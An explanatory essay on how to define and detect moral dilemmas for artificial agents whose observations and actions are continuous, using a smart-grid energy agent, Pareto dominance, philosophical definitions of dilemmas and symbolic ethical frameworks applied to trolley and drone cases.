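# Defining moral dilemmas for artificial agents whose situations and values are continuous

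## Why an agent needs a test for moral dilemmas

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build moral considerations into machines' decisions. Much of it concerns conflicts between moral values. A machine that has to respect several values will sometimes have no action that serves them all, and its designers must decide beforehand whether it should then choose alone or ask a person. If it should ask, it needs a test, which is a calculation that separates the situations in which it may go ahead from those in which it should ask. Such tests exist for machines that choose from a short list of described options, but they are harder to build for machines whose observations and actions are continuous quantities, such as amounts of energy.

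### An agent that manages a building's energy

*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) describes a simulated case of this harder kind. In a small neighbourhood electricity network, or smart grid, each building (a household, an office or a school) has its own software agent. The buildings share the output of a local hydroelectric plant. Each also produces a little energy, for instance from solar panels, stores it in a battery, and can trade with the national grid, whose power comes from more polluting sources.

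*Multi-agent learning of ethical behaviours, combining symbolic reasoning and numeric learning* (Chaput, 2022) lists the eleven numbers an agent observes at every step and the six that make up its action. Three observations describe the building: its stored energy, comfort and payoff. The other eight describe the whole grid: the hour, the energy available, and measures of equity, waste, autonomy, exclusion, well-being and over-consumption. The action sets how much energy to consume from the local grid, consume from the battery, store, give away, buy and sell. All seventeen numbers range from 0 to 1, so 0.5 for "buy" means half of the building's maximum.

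The agent follows four moral values: well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability. These often do not conflict. When the plant produces plenty of energy, the agent can meet its building's needs and leave the rest to the neighbours. In a shortage, drawing on the local grid keeps the occupants comfortable but leaves less for everyone else. Buying from the national grid leaves the neighbours' supply alone, but it costs money and pollutes. Going without the extra energy avoids these problems but makes the occupants less comfortable.

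*Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, a thesis chapter on the simulator, gives this mixture of easy and hard moments as its reason for preferring the grid to the trolley problem. In the trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Philosophers devised it to bring out the difference between killing and letting die, and every instance of it is hard. An agent that runs a building all year has to tell the hard situations from the easy ones. The simulator simplifies real grids, though Ubiant, an industrial partner with expertise in the field, helped make it reasonably realistic.

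### Rewards, scores and continuous quantities

Each *agent* in the simulator is a program that makes decisions and learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with numerical feedback. A *situation* is the state of the world as the agent observes it, described here by the eleven numbers. An *action* is what the agent does in response, chosen here from the six options. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the action was but does not indicate which action would have been best.

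A reward covers only one step. Selling all the battery's energy at noon may earn a good reward for affordability but leave the building short in the evening. Learning algorithms therefore also estimate the long-run merit of an action in a situation, which combines the immediate reward with the rewards the agent can expect afterwards. This estimate is called a Q-value, written Q(s, a) for action a in situation s, and Chaput and colleagues also call it an "interest". An agent with several moral values can keep a separate estimate, or *value score*, for each of them. In the smart grid, Q(s, a) becomes a list of four value scores, which the agent learns from a *reward vector*, a list of four rewards.

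A domain is *discrete* when someone can list its members, such as pulling the trolley lever or leaving it alone. It is *continuous* when its members vary by degrees. A designer can approximate a continuous domain with a list, but each added parameter multiplies the list's length. If the smart-grid agent can consume any whole number of watt-hours from 0 to 1,000, it has 1,001 possible actions. If it also chooses how much to buy, using the same range and steps, it has 1,001 × 1,001, or just over a million. With all six of its parameters, it would have about 10¹⁸.

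There are also too many situations for anyone to go through in advance and mark the dilemmas by hand, because the eleven numbers that describe a situation will hardly ever repeat exactly. The learning algorithm narrows the actions down to a few dozen candidates at each step, but their scores are still real numbers, so any test for a dilemma has to work on differences of degree.

### What a single reward leaves out

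Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single number as its reward, so a designer with four moral values has to merge them. Suppose, for simplicity, that only well-being and equity matter and that scores run from 0 to 1. (Learned scores can run higher because they accumulate rewards over time.) The agent has three actions, with scores of (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1). *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, the same thesis's chapter on moral conflict, uses these figures to show the effect of averaging. All three actions average 0.5, so an agent that has only the averages has no basis for choosing between them. Yet the first action serves both values equally, the second sacrifices equity entirely and the third sacrifices well-being.

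| Scores (well-being, equity) | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Taking the minimum instead of the average separates the balanced action from the two extreme ones, but it does so by deciding the moral question in favour of balance, whatever the occupants would have wanted. It also gives (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) the same score, although the second is far better for equity and no worse for well-being.

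Other formulas also give the same reward to different combinations of scores. One of the rewards in the 2023 work on the grid is a weighted sum, 0.8 times a score for avoiding over-consumption plus 0.2 times a score for comfort. Full restraint with no comfort gives 0.8, and so does a restraint of 0.75 with full comfort. Multiplying the scores penalizes low values more heavily, but scores of (0.1, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.3) both give 0.09. Any continuous formula that combines several numbers into one will give the same result for some different inputs.

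The weights in a weighted sum can themselves express a moral choice. If somebody meant 0.8 and 0.2 to fix what comfort is worth, and meant them for every situation, then two actions with the same total are equally good by that standard. *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, by Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, gives reasons to doubt both conditions. A single merged reward leaves the choice of weights to engineers when it should be open to users and others with a stake in it. It also makes the agent's behaviour harder to explain and cannot follow preferences that change. For example, someone who cannot stand the cold may put well-being before ecology in winter but not in summer. Nor does the agent's behaviour follow the weights in simple proportion, so a user who sets them may not get the behaviour they intended.

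The same paper gives some evidence that the conflicts are real, at least in the simulator. After 10,000 training steps, Chaput and colleagues drew twenty sets of weights at random and had one agent follow each set for another 10,000 steps. One of these agents earned an average reward of about 0.8 on both well-being and affordability, among the highest of the twenty, and about 0.4 on equity, the lowest. A merged score would have hidden that pattern. All twenty agents scored around 0.2 on environmental sustainability, which Chaput and colleagues take as a sign that the objective is difficult to learn. Because that score stayed low whichever value the agent favoured, it is weak evidence of a conflict with the other values.

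### Comparing actions without weighing the values

An agent that gives each action a single score can pick the action with the highest score, but if it keeps four scores separate, there may be no best action. It can still compare some actions without deciding which moral value matters more.

One action *Pareto-dominates* another if it scores at least as well on every moral value and better on at least one. In symbols, a list of scores x dominates a list y when xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every value i and xⱼ > yⱼ for at least one value j. The *Pareto front* is the set of actions that no other available action dominates.

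Suppose action A scores (0.8, 0.7) on well-being and equity, action B scores (0.75, 0.3) and action C scores (0.5, 0.9). A dominates B because it is better on both values. C does not dominate B, but one dominating action is enough to keep B off the front. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because A is better for well-being and C is better for equity, so the front consists of A and C. In the earlier example, with scores of (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all three actions are on the front.

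B is worse than A on both values, so the agent has no reason to ask anyone about B. The choice between A and C, however, depends on how much well-being should count against equity. It is less clear whether the agent should stop to ask about this choice, because the occupants might find A good enough on both values and prefer not to be asked.

### When to hand the choice to a person

The agent needs a rule that it can compute at every step from what it already has: the situation, the candidate actions with their value scores, and any settings its user has supplied. The simplest version returns yes if the choice is a dilemma and no otherwise, and the agent asks a person to decide whenever the result is yes. A graded version would return a number for how severe the conflict is, and the agent would ask only when that number was above some cut-off.

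Some designs need no such rule because the agent never consults the user. Chaput and colleagues describe one, Ethicaa, in which each agent has a ranked list of ethical principles. It discards the actions that do not satisfy its preferred principle, then applies the next principle, until one action remains. Somebody therefore has to fix the ranking in advance, for situations that nobody has yet seen. In the paper on dilemmas, Chaput and colleagues call foreseeing every context and stating one's preferences for it daunting, if not unfeasible. They add that a machine that picked at random, or minimised the total harm, would be unlikely to choose as people expect. They argue this from the nature of the conflicts and report no survey of users.

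A test can fail by not flagging a dilemma when the user would have wanted a say. This is a *missed dilemma*, and it leaves the agent to decide alone. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* describes a design in which an agent that finds no dilemma takes the acceptable action with the highest total score. After a missed dilemma, the agent therefore chooses by total score, even though that score could not show the conflict. The user might have rejected the outcome, and may never learn that there was a choice to make.

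The opposite failure is a *needless question*, which the agent asks when the user would have been content to let it act. In the smart-grid prototype, a question takes some work to answer. The user compares the two to seven remaining actions by their parameters and scores, then sets a lower and an upper limit on each of the eleven observations to define the situations where the same answer should apply. Users won't want to be woken at night to do this, and if the agent asked at every step, they would still have to make every decision themselves.

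Poor estimates also cause needless questions. An action that the agent has tried only once may, by luck, appear to score (1, 0.3) when its true scores are (0.75, 0.3). If the alternative scores (0.8, 0.7), the agent would place both actions on the Pareto front and see a trade-off that does not exist.

According to the thesis chapter, missing a dilemma is worse than asking the user unnecessarily, because a burdensome system at least does not act against its user's wishes. The chapter therefore advises users to set demanding standards, so that the agent asks too often rather than too rarely. The one trial with a person gives this advice some support. One of the system's authors played the user and set standards so high that the agent flagged all 10,000 steps as dilemmas. The agent still asked only 42 questions, most of them in the first 50 steps, because it reused each answer in similar situations.

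So over-flagging placed little burden on the one expert user. But an agent can't use a test that flags every step to identify which steps are hard. Reusing answers is also risky. The second and third answers covered roughly 400 and 800 situations, so a careless reply would have applied to just as many. Neither the chapter nor the paper measures how either error affects ordinary users.

Counting a test's errors requires a standard that does not come from the test itself. Whether an agent asked needlessly or was wrong to stay silent depends on what counts as a dilemma, and definitions differ. Philosophers usually mean a conflict of moral requirements in which neither overrides the other. The designer of a smart grid may mean only a moment when the occupants would want to choose for themselves.

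## Choosing which idea of a dilemma to encode

In everyday speech a dilemma can be any hard choice, but philosophers use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out the usual definition in four clauses and takes the last of them from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's book *Moral Dilemmas* (1988). A person faces a genuine dilemma when:

1. they have a moral requirement to do each of two (or more) acts;
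2. they can do each act;
3. they cannot do both;
4. neither requirement overrides the other.

A requirement is stronger than a reason to act. There are reasons to give to any good charity, but someone who can afford only one gift does not wrong the others. Sinnott-Armstrong (1987), in *Moral Dilemmas and 'Ought and Ought Not'*, recommends defining dilemmas by requirements because "ought" can also cover moral ideals, which a person may fall short of without breaking any requirement.

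The person must be able to do each act on its own, because otherwise a demand that nobody could meet would count as half of a dilemma. Usually a fact about the world stops the person from doing both. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen (2011) describes Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven and another at a distant gym at the same hour. She could keep both promises if the gym were inside the airport.

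One requirement overrides another when it carries more weight in the circumstances, so a person who follows it does the right thing. In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, McConnell (1978) gives the example of helping an accident victim, which overrides a promise to meet a friend for lunch.

### Three cases

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether a man should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since lost his mind. The man ought to return what he borrowed, and he ought to protect people from harm. Most readers find the answer easy, because preventing harm overrides the debt and the man can still return the weapon once his friend has recovered. The two duties conflict, but the case is not a genuine dilemma because it fails the fourth clause.

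Jean-Paul Sartre described a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French forces, but he lived with his mother and was her only consolation. Philosophers disagree about whether this case passes the fourth clause. Some attribute the difficulty to uncertainty about consequences. On their view, the student should enlist if he knew he would make a difference to the war, and stay if he knew he would make none. Others hold that the two obligations are equally weighty and that better forecasts would not help.

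The third case comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that she must choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she refuses, both will die. The same principle gives her a reason to save each child, so neither reason can override the other. Philosophers call such cases symmetrical.

Sophie's case shows why a ranking of principles, like the one in the Ethicaa design, cannot settle every conflict. In a symmetrical case like hers, the same principle supports both options, so a ranking cannot choose between them. Ranking is doubtful even when different principles conflict, since preventing a mild harm need not outweigh keeping an important promise. Sophie's case is also awkward for an agent that keeps one score for each moral value. If saving either child scores the same on a value such as protecting life, the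 agent finds a tie on that value and no conflict between values. To detect the conflict, it would need a separate score for each child's claim.

### Whether the definition leads to a contradiction

Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross assumed that an adequate moral theory does not allow genuine dilemmas. If genuine dilemmas are impossible because the idea is contradictory, a designer who encoded it literally would get a test that never flags anything. Philosophers have tried to show that the idea is contradictory with two arguments in deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation.

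Write OA for "the person ought to do A" and ¬ for "not". In the student's case, let A be enlisting and B be staying with his mother. OA and OB do not contradict each other, even if he cannot do both. Nor do OA and O¬A, because the contradictory of "he ought to enlist" is "it is not the case that he ought to enlist", which is weaker than "he ought not to enlist". So each argument has to add two principles. The argument from inheritance runs as follows:

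1. OA.
2. OB.
3. He cannot do both A and B.
4. Necessarily, if he does B, he does not do A. (From 3.)
5. If doing B necessarily means not doing A, then OB implies O¬A. (Inheritance of obligation.)
6. O¬A. (From 2, 4 and 5.)
7. OA implies ¬O¬A. (Deontic consistency.)
8. ¬O¬A. (From 1 and 7.)

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. Inheritance is the principle that a person who ought to do something also ought to do whatever it necessarily involves. If the student ought to stay, and staying rules out enlisting, he ought not to enlist. Deontic consistency is the principle that an act cannot be both obligatory and forbidden. It follows from two simpler principles, that whatever is obligatory is permissible and that an act is permissible exactly when it is not forbidden.

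The argument from agglomeration keeps lines 1 to 3 and continues differently:

4. If OA and OB, then O(A and B). (Agglomeration.)
5. O(A and B). (From 1, 2 and 4.)
6. If O(A and B), then he can do A and B. ("Ought" implies "can".)
7. It is not the case that O(A and B). (From 3 and 6.)

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other. Agglomeration combines separate obligations into one, so if the student ought to enlist and ought to stay, then he ought to do both. The principle that "ought" implies "can" means that nobody is obligated to do what they cannot do.

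Both arguments are valid, so anyone who accepts genuine dilemmas must reject at least one added principle in each. Most of the debate has been about agglomeration and "ought" implies "can". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Bernard Williams's essay "Ethical Consistency" (1965) may explain this focus. It judges the argument from inheritance to be stronger, because its principles look more like truths about the concept of obligation.

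### Which principle to give up

E. J. Lemmon gave up the principle that "ought" implies "can". He held that the student ought to do two things that the student cannot do together, and that the case is therefore a counterexample. Lemmon was less willing to give up deontic consistency. He wrote that without it, deontic logic would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

Williams kept "ought" implies "can" and rejected agglomeration. He argued that a person who understands the conflict thinks that they ought to do each thing, not that they ought to do both, just as they can do each but not both. Bas van Fraassen also rejected agglomeration, in 1973.

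Giving up agglomeration altogether blocks some reasonable inferences. Beirlaen borrows an example from the logician John Horty. Smith ought by law to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. The natural conclusion is that he ought to perform alternative service, but deriving it in standard deontic logic requires agglomeration to combine the two obligations into one. Beirlaen therefore lets two obligations combine only if the person can fulfil both. Mary may combine a promise for seven o'clock with one for ten, but not two promises for seven o'clock in different places.

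Sinnott-Armstrong had considered almost the same restriction in 1987 and called it ad hoc unless somebody could justify it independently. Beirlaen would presumably reply that the restriction fits how people reason when their obligations don't conflict. This partly justifies the restriction but doesn't explain why obligations should stop combining exactly where dilemmas begin.

Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that a set of moral rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which everybody can obey all of them. For example, a defence lawyer has a duty to keep a client's confidences and a duty to tell the court about the client's perjury. These rules are consistent by Marcus's definition because lawyers could obey both in a world where clients never lied under oath. But a lawyer whose client has just lied can't obey both, and the definition doesn't help them choose.

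None of these proposals addresses the argument from inheritance. The usual response is to deny inheritance, because the principle has odd consequences. Someone can help the victim of a robbery only if there was a robbery, so if helping is obligatory, inheritance seems to make the robbery obligatory too. Logicians call this the Good Samaritan paradox. Sinnott-Armstrong attacks deontic consistency instead. When someone says "you ought to enlist", listeners normally infer that enlisting is permitted. He argues that the speaker suggests this but the sentence does not entail it. The speaker can cancel the suggestion by adding "but you also ought not to", and so can assert both without contradiction.

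### Denying that there are dilemmas

Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman accept the principles and conclude that genuine dilemmas are impossible. Conee writes that the idea that two absolute obligations could conflict "is absolutely, unconditionally, and not merely prima facie incredible". Philosophers who hold this view still have to explain the cases that appear to be dilemmas.

Those who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist can explain many of the proposed cases. In Plato's case, one requirement plainly overrides the other. In the case of Sartre's student, one may override the other even if nobody can tell which. McConnell compares this to a historian whose evidence is split between two hypotheses. The historian may be unable to tell which is correct, but does not conclude that neither is. So the lack of a convincing answer about what the student should do is not enough to show that he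 faces a genuine dilemma.

Sophie's case needs a different reply, because neither requirement can override the other. Zimmerman and others say that Sophie has a single *disjunctive* requirement, to save one child or the other. In symbols, O(A or B) replaces OA and OB. If she saves either child, she has done what she ought to do. Similarly, few people would say that a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers does wrong whichever one they save.

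Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, extends the reply to every conflict that has no solution. He distinguishes a prima facie obligation, which holds unless something outweighs it, from an all-things-considered obligation, which remains after weighing. When two prima facie obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other, the only all-things-considered obligation is to fulfil one or the other.

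The disjunctive reply works best for what philosophers call obligation dilemmas, in which a person must choose which good thing to do. It works less well for prohibition dilemmas, in which everything the person can do seems forbidden. The student's case, if it is a genuine dilemma, is an obligation dilemma. Sophie's is a prohibition dilemma, because she must condemn one of her children whatever she does. "You must condemn one or the other" sounds less like a duty she could fulfill with a clear conscience.

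In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, Sayre-McCord (2013) argues that moral considerations favour the disjunctive reply even here. Saying that Sophie does wrong whatever she does holds her to a standard she cannot meet, and so treats a victim as a wrongdoer. He asks readers to take any moral theory that allows dilemmas and, wherever it demands both A and B of someone who cannot do both, replace that demand with a demand for A or B. The new theory keeps the old one's other principles but makes no impossible demands. If such demands are unfair by the old theory's standards, as they are by most theories' standards, then the new theory is better by those same standards.

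He raises a serious objection to his own argument. Two people could work out a fairer set of laws than their country's, but that would give them no reason to think those were the actual laws. Likewise, he may have described a better morality than the one people have. He answers that morality differs from law because part of working out what the moral principles are is asking which ones have a legitimate claim on people's allegiance. The argument is therefore unlikely to persuade someone who thinks that morality may just be unfair.

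*The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* (Rajczi, 2002) traces the disagreement to whether some moral requirements are absolute, meaning that no benefit can outweigh them. If a person always weighs the reasons on each side, and "ought" implies "can", then either the reasons favor one act or the two acts tie, and a tie requires at most that the person do one or the other. Absolute requirements make dilemmas possible. Even then, a person can often obey an absolute rule against killing or torture by doing nothing, so a dilemma arises only if doing nothing can also be absolutely wrong. Suppose that torturing a terrorist is the only way to find a bomb. If torture and letting people die are both absolutely forbidden, no option is permissible.

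Software designs can also differ in whether they allow dilemmas. An agent that adds up weighted scores always ranks one action highest or finds a tie, so it cannot represent a dilemma. An agent that sets a fixed minimum for each moral value can represent one, because every available action may fall below at least one minimum.

### Guilt as evidence

Defenders of dilemmas also appeal to how people feel afterwards. They argue that the student will rightly feel guilty about leaving his mother if he enlists, and about not fighting if he stays. Guilt is appropriate only when a person has done wrong, so he does wrong either way and his dilemma is genuine. Williams and Marcus are the best-known proponents of this argument from *moral residue*, the guilt or unmet claims that remain after a person has acted.

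McConnell objects that the argument assumes its conclusion. Some painful feeling is appropriate, but it could be regret, which a person can feel without having done wrong. The Stanford entry gives Edmund Santurri's example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will deeply regret the pain she causes, even though she is right to operate. Anyone who insists that the student should feel guilt rather than just regret must already believe that he did wrong.

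The link between guilt and wrongdoing is also too weak to support the argument. A careful driver who kills a child whose sled slides under his car may feel guilty for years. He did nothing wrong, yet most people would find it strange if he felt no guilt. Someone who breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need still owes the other party an apology. Fives (2024), in *Moral Obligation as a Conclusive Reason*, raises a different objection to Williams, arguing that explaining why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason takes a further step.

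These objections show that guilt and regret cannot establish that there are dilemmas, though there may still be some. They also mean that a designer cannot check an agent's test for dilemmas by asking residents which of the agent's decisions they regretted, because the answers would include easy decisions in which something of value was lost, as well as hard ones.

### Options that nobody can rank

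Another family of ideas starts from choices in which neither option seems better, yet the two don't seem equal. These ideas don't use requirements.

The *small-improvement argument* leads to the conclusion that two options can fail to be equally good even when neither is better. Suppose a resident compares two plans for the evening. One keeps the flat warm but draws heavily on the neighbourhood's shared energy, and the other lets the flat cool and leaves more for the neighbours. After careful thought, she judges neither plan better. A version of the warm plan that also saved her ten cents would be better than the original warm plan. If the original warm plan and the cool plan were equally good, this improved version would have to be better than the cool plan too. But ten cents may not settle the matter for her, and that seems reasonable. If it doesn't, the original plans were not equally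 good.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls such options *incommensurable*. He identifies incommensurability by the fact that slightly improving one option does not make it better than the other. On his account, there is no rational ranking of the options, and choosing either one is not a mistake.

In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), Ruth Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but holds that the items are still comparable. She says they can be *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her main argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a very bad sculptor, Talentlessi, and improves him in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Talentlessi is clearly less creative than Mozart at the start, so the two are comparable, and it's hard to believe that one small step could make a comparable pair incomparable.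 If no step does so, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. Yet neither is better and they are not equal, so they must be on a par.

Critics have attacked both arguments. The resident may not know which plan is better, which would explain why the ten cents doesn't settle her choice. John Broome suggested that "better than" is vague, like "bald", so in the middle of the range it is neither true nor false that one option is better. Chang's series of small steps also resembles the old puzzle of the heap of sand, where removing one grain never seems to matter, though removing thousands does.

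A person can be unable to rank two options without facing a genuine dilemma. Someone choosing between two good careers, for example, may be unable to rank them but does no wrong by taking either. Conversely, Sophie faces a terrible choice even though only one value is at stake. Thomas Nagel connects unranked options with dilemmas. He argues that some conflicts between justice, utility and other sources of value have no resolution because these sources cannot always be compared. Such a conflict is a dilemma in the four-clause sense only if each side is also a requirement.

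The small-improvement argument gives designers a reason not to define a dilemma as a choice between equally good options. When scores are real numbers, exact ties are rare, and even a tiny change to one score would end the dilemma. Something similar happens when actions are compared by Pareto dominance. The two actions in the earlier example scored (0.8, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.9) on well-being and equity, and both were on the Pareto front. If the first improves to (0.81, 0.7), it dominates its old version but still doesn't dominate the other action. This doesn't show that the values are incommensurable, because Pareto comparison ignores how much one value is worth in terms of another. It leaves the two actions unranked even for a user who could rank them immediately.

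### Conflicts in the facts and conflicts of knowledge

A conflict between two requirements is *epistemic* if the person cannot tell which one prevails, and *ontological* if neither prevails, whatever the person knows. Both sides of the debate agree that epistemic conflicts occur. Only ontological conflicts can be genuine dilemmas.

When a learning agent sees a trade-off only because its estimates are poor, the conflict is epistemic. More training could remove such a conflict, but not one caused by a real shortage of energy.

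*Artificial Moral Advisors* (Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin, 2023), a paper on software that helps people with moral decisions, divides dilemmas into three classes by cause.

| Class | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | The same reason supports each of two incompatible acts | Sophie must choose between her children |
| Ethical | Values or ethical frameworks clash, and the person must decide which has priority | A businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault |
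| Epistemic | The person misses part of the context or cannot predict the consequences | Someone starts a washing machine without knowing that the grid is under strain |

Their classes don't quite match the philosophers' distinction. They reserve "ontological" for symmetrical cases, while the usual sense covers any conflict in which neither requirement overrides the other. Their epistemic class is broader than usual, since it includes the person with the washing machine, who does not even know that comfort and ecology conflict. They give this example when they describe how an advisor could reveal a hidden dilemma.

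The businesswoman is a poor example of a moral dilemma under the four-clause definition. Her conscience gives her a reason to stop and call for help, and her ambition gives her a reason to go on. Williams explicitly set aside conflicts between a moral judgement and a non-moral desire. If ambition creates no moral requirement, her case fails the first clause, however torn she feels. The designer of the smart-grid agent must similarly decide whether comfort and low bills are moral values or just things that residents want. Chaput's simulator treats well-being and affordability as moral values, so a conflict between comfort and equity meets the clause.

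The classes are useful for deciding what help to offer. An epistemic dilemma calls for more information or a better forecast, and an ethical one calls for a decision about priorities. In a symmetrical ontological dilemma, neither will give a reason to prefer one option. But the formal test that Tassella and colleagues propose flags any situation in which no action is good enough by the user's own standards, whatever the cause, so it does not sort dilemmas into these classes.

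### What a test has to keep

A designer has to translate the four-clause definition before using it, because philosophers speak of doing A and doing B as separate acts. The smart-grid agent takes one action at a time, and that action sets six amounts together. For this agent, "doing both" means finding one action that serves both moral values well enough. The agent can also compromise in ways Sophie cannot, for example by drawing half as much energy, though whether that is enough depends on what each value requires.

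| Clause | Counterpart for an agent with value scores | Result of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement to do each | A minimum score on each moral value | Any trade-off can count as a dilemma |
| Can do each | For each value, some available action reaches its minimum | Demands that no action could meet count as dilemmas |
| Cannot do both | No single action reaches every minimum | The agent asks even when it has an acceptable action |
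| Neither overrides | A judgement that no value takes priority here | Conflicts with a clear answer also count as dilemmas |

The first and third clauses matter most. A value score measures how good an action is, but someone has to set a minimum score before the agent can fail a requirement. With a minimum for each value, the agent can check whether any available action meets them all. If none does, the situation resembles a prohibition dilemma, because every available action falls short of some requirement. Defenders of dilemmas may find this kind safer to encode, because Peter Vallentyne has argued that plausible principles of deontic logic rule out obligation dilemmas but leave prohibition dilemmas possible.

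The "can do each" clause is easy to omit when encoding the definition. If a resident demands more comfort than any action could provide during a power cut, the agent will find no acceptable action, even if no other value conflicts with comfort. The test needs an extra check to distinguish this shortfall from a conflict between values.

The overriding clause is the hardest to compute and the easiest to omit. To apply it, the agent would need to know which value matters more in each situation, and if it knew that, it would seldom need to ask the user. Without the clause, the test also flags conflicts like Plato's, where the answer is obvious to any person. The agent then asks some needless questions, but the user can judge which value matters more. If an agent chooses from a short list of described options, its designers can sometimes write the priorities down in advance, and a program can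 then apply this clause too.

A test without the overriding clause can be used whether or not there are genuine dilemmas in the philosophers' sense, because it does not detect them. Someone who agrees with McConnell can take a flag to mean that the agent doesn't know which requirement prevails. Someone who prefers the disjunctive reply can say that several actions are permissible and that the resident should choose among them. A defender of dilemmas will say that each option involves a wrong and that a person should decide which wrong to commit. All three have a reason to want the agent to stop and ask.

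They would disagree about the status of the resident's answer. If there is a correct answer that the agent doesn't know, the resident could get it wrong, and for some decisions the agent should perhaps consult an expert instead. If the options are on a par, there is no correct ranking to discover, and the agent can learn only what the resident chooses. The wording of the question can stay neutral between these views. "No available action meets all your standards" is true on any of them, but "every available action is wrong" would commit the agent to the claim that genuine dilemmas exist.

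## Testing for a dilemma among a finite list of options

Symbolic AI describes the world in statements that are either true or false and draws conclusions from them by explicit rules. A designer using it can write out the options, the moral requirements and the links between them, and a program can check whether any option meets every requirement.

Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2015), in *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems*, called for methods of detecting ethical conflicts. One of their cases is a medical monitor that detects risky behaviour in a patient who does not want his privacy invaded. They hold that there is no right way to manage a conflict like this. The monitor could delay the decision, hand it to someone else, give up one of its goals or look for more information, but it must first detect the conflict.

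### Facts, decisions and three moral theories

*How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2016) presents a formal model for agents that face dilemmas. A *fact* in this model has two opposite values, such as "five people are alive" and "five people are dead". A *decision* is a choice to act or to do nothing. Each decision leads to an event, which changes some of the facts. The agent knows all its possible decisions and all their effects.

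One of their cases is a variant of the trolley problem in which a trolley is heading for five people. The agent is on a bridge above the track, next to a man heavy enough to stop the trolley. If the agent pushes him off, he will die and the five will live.

| Decision | Event | Positive fact | Negative fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | The trolley hits the man | Five people alive | The man dead |
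| Do nothing | The trolley hits the five | The man alive | Five people dead |

The program then applies three moral theories, which Bonnemains and colleagues call ethical frameworks. Each one classes a decision as acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined.

*Utilitarian ethics* considers only consequences. One decision is better than another if both its positive and its negative facts are preferable. Five people alive is preferable to one, and one death is preferable to five, so pushing the man is acceptable and doing nothing is unacceptable. If only one comparison had favoured pushing, both decisions would have been undetermined.

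Under *deontological ethics*, whether a decision is acceptable depends only on its nature, which the designer labels good, neutral or bad. Bonnemains and colleagues label pushing the man bad and doing nothing neutral. Bad decisions are unacceptable, so pushing the man is unacceptable and doing nothing is acceptable, the reverse of the utilitarian verdicts.

The *doctrine of double effect* is a principle about acts that have both good and bad effects. In the model, a decision has to pass three rules:

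1. The decision is good or neutral in itself.
2. No negative fact is a means to a positive one.
3. The negative facts are in proportion to the positive ones.

Pushing the man fails the first rule because it is bad in itself, and the second because his death is the means of saving the five. It passes the third, since Bonnemains and colleagues assume that one death is proportionate to saving five lives. Doing nothing passes the first two rules but fails the third, because five deaths are out of proportion to one life saved. Neither decision is therefore permissible under double effect.

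In the ordinary trolley problem, the agent diverts the trolley by pulling a switch. Bonnemains and colleagues label this decision neutral, and the one person's death is not a means of saving the others. All three theories accept pulling the switch.

*Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) refined the model and added a military case. A drone is on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. The launcher fires at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile, which would destroy the drone and leave the factory in danger, or continue its mission and let the missile harm the civilians.

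| Case | Decision | Utilitarian ethics | Deontology | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the trolley | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Switch | Do nothing | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Bridge | Push the man | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Bridge | Do nothing | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Drone | Block the missile | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
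| Drone | Continue the mission | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on the proportion rule |

The utilitarian verdicts on the drone depend on a rule that human lives always count for more than goods. Without that rule, the program cannot compare the civilians with the factory, and both decisions are undetermined.

The last entry in the table depends on how the program compares several facts at once. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. If each negative fact has to be proportionate to only one positive fact, saving the factory is enough and continuing the mission is acceptable. If each has to be proportionate to every positive fact, continuing is unacceptable because saving the drone is too small a gain.

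### From verdicts to a test

In 2016, Bonnemains and colleagues defined an ethical dilemma as a situation in which it is "impossible to make a decision without overriding one of our principles". They use "overriding" to mean going against a principle, whereas philosophers use it to mean that one requirement outweighs another. The 2016 definition therefore has no equivalent of the fourth clause in the philosophers' definition, so it counts easy cases such as Plato's borrowed weapon as dilemmas.

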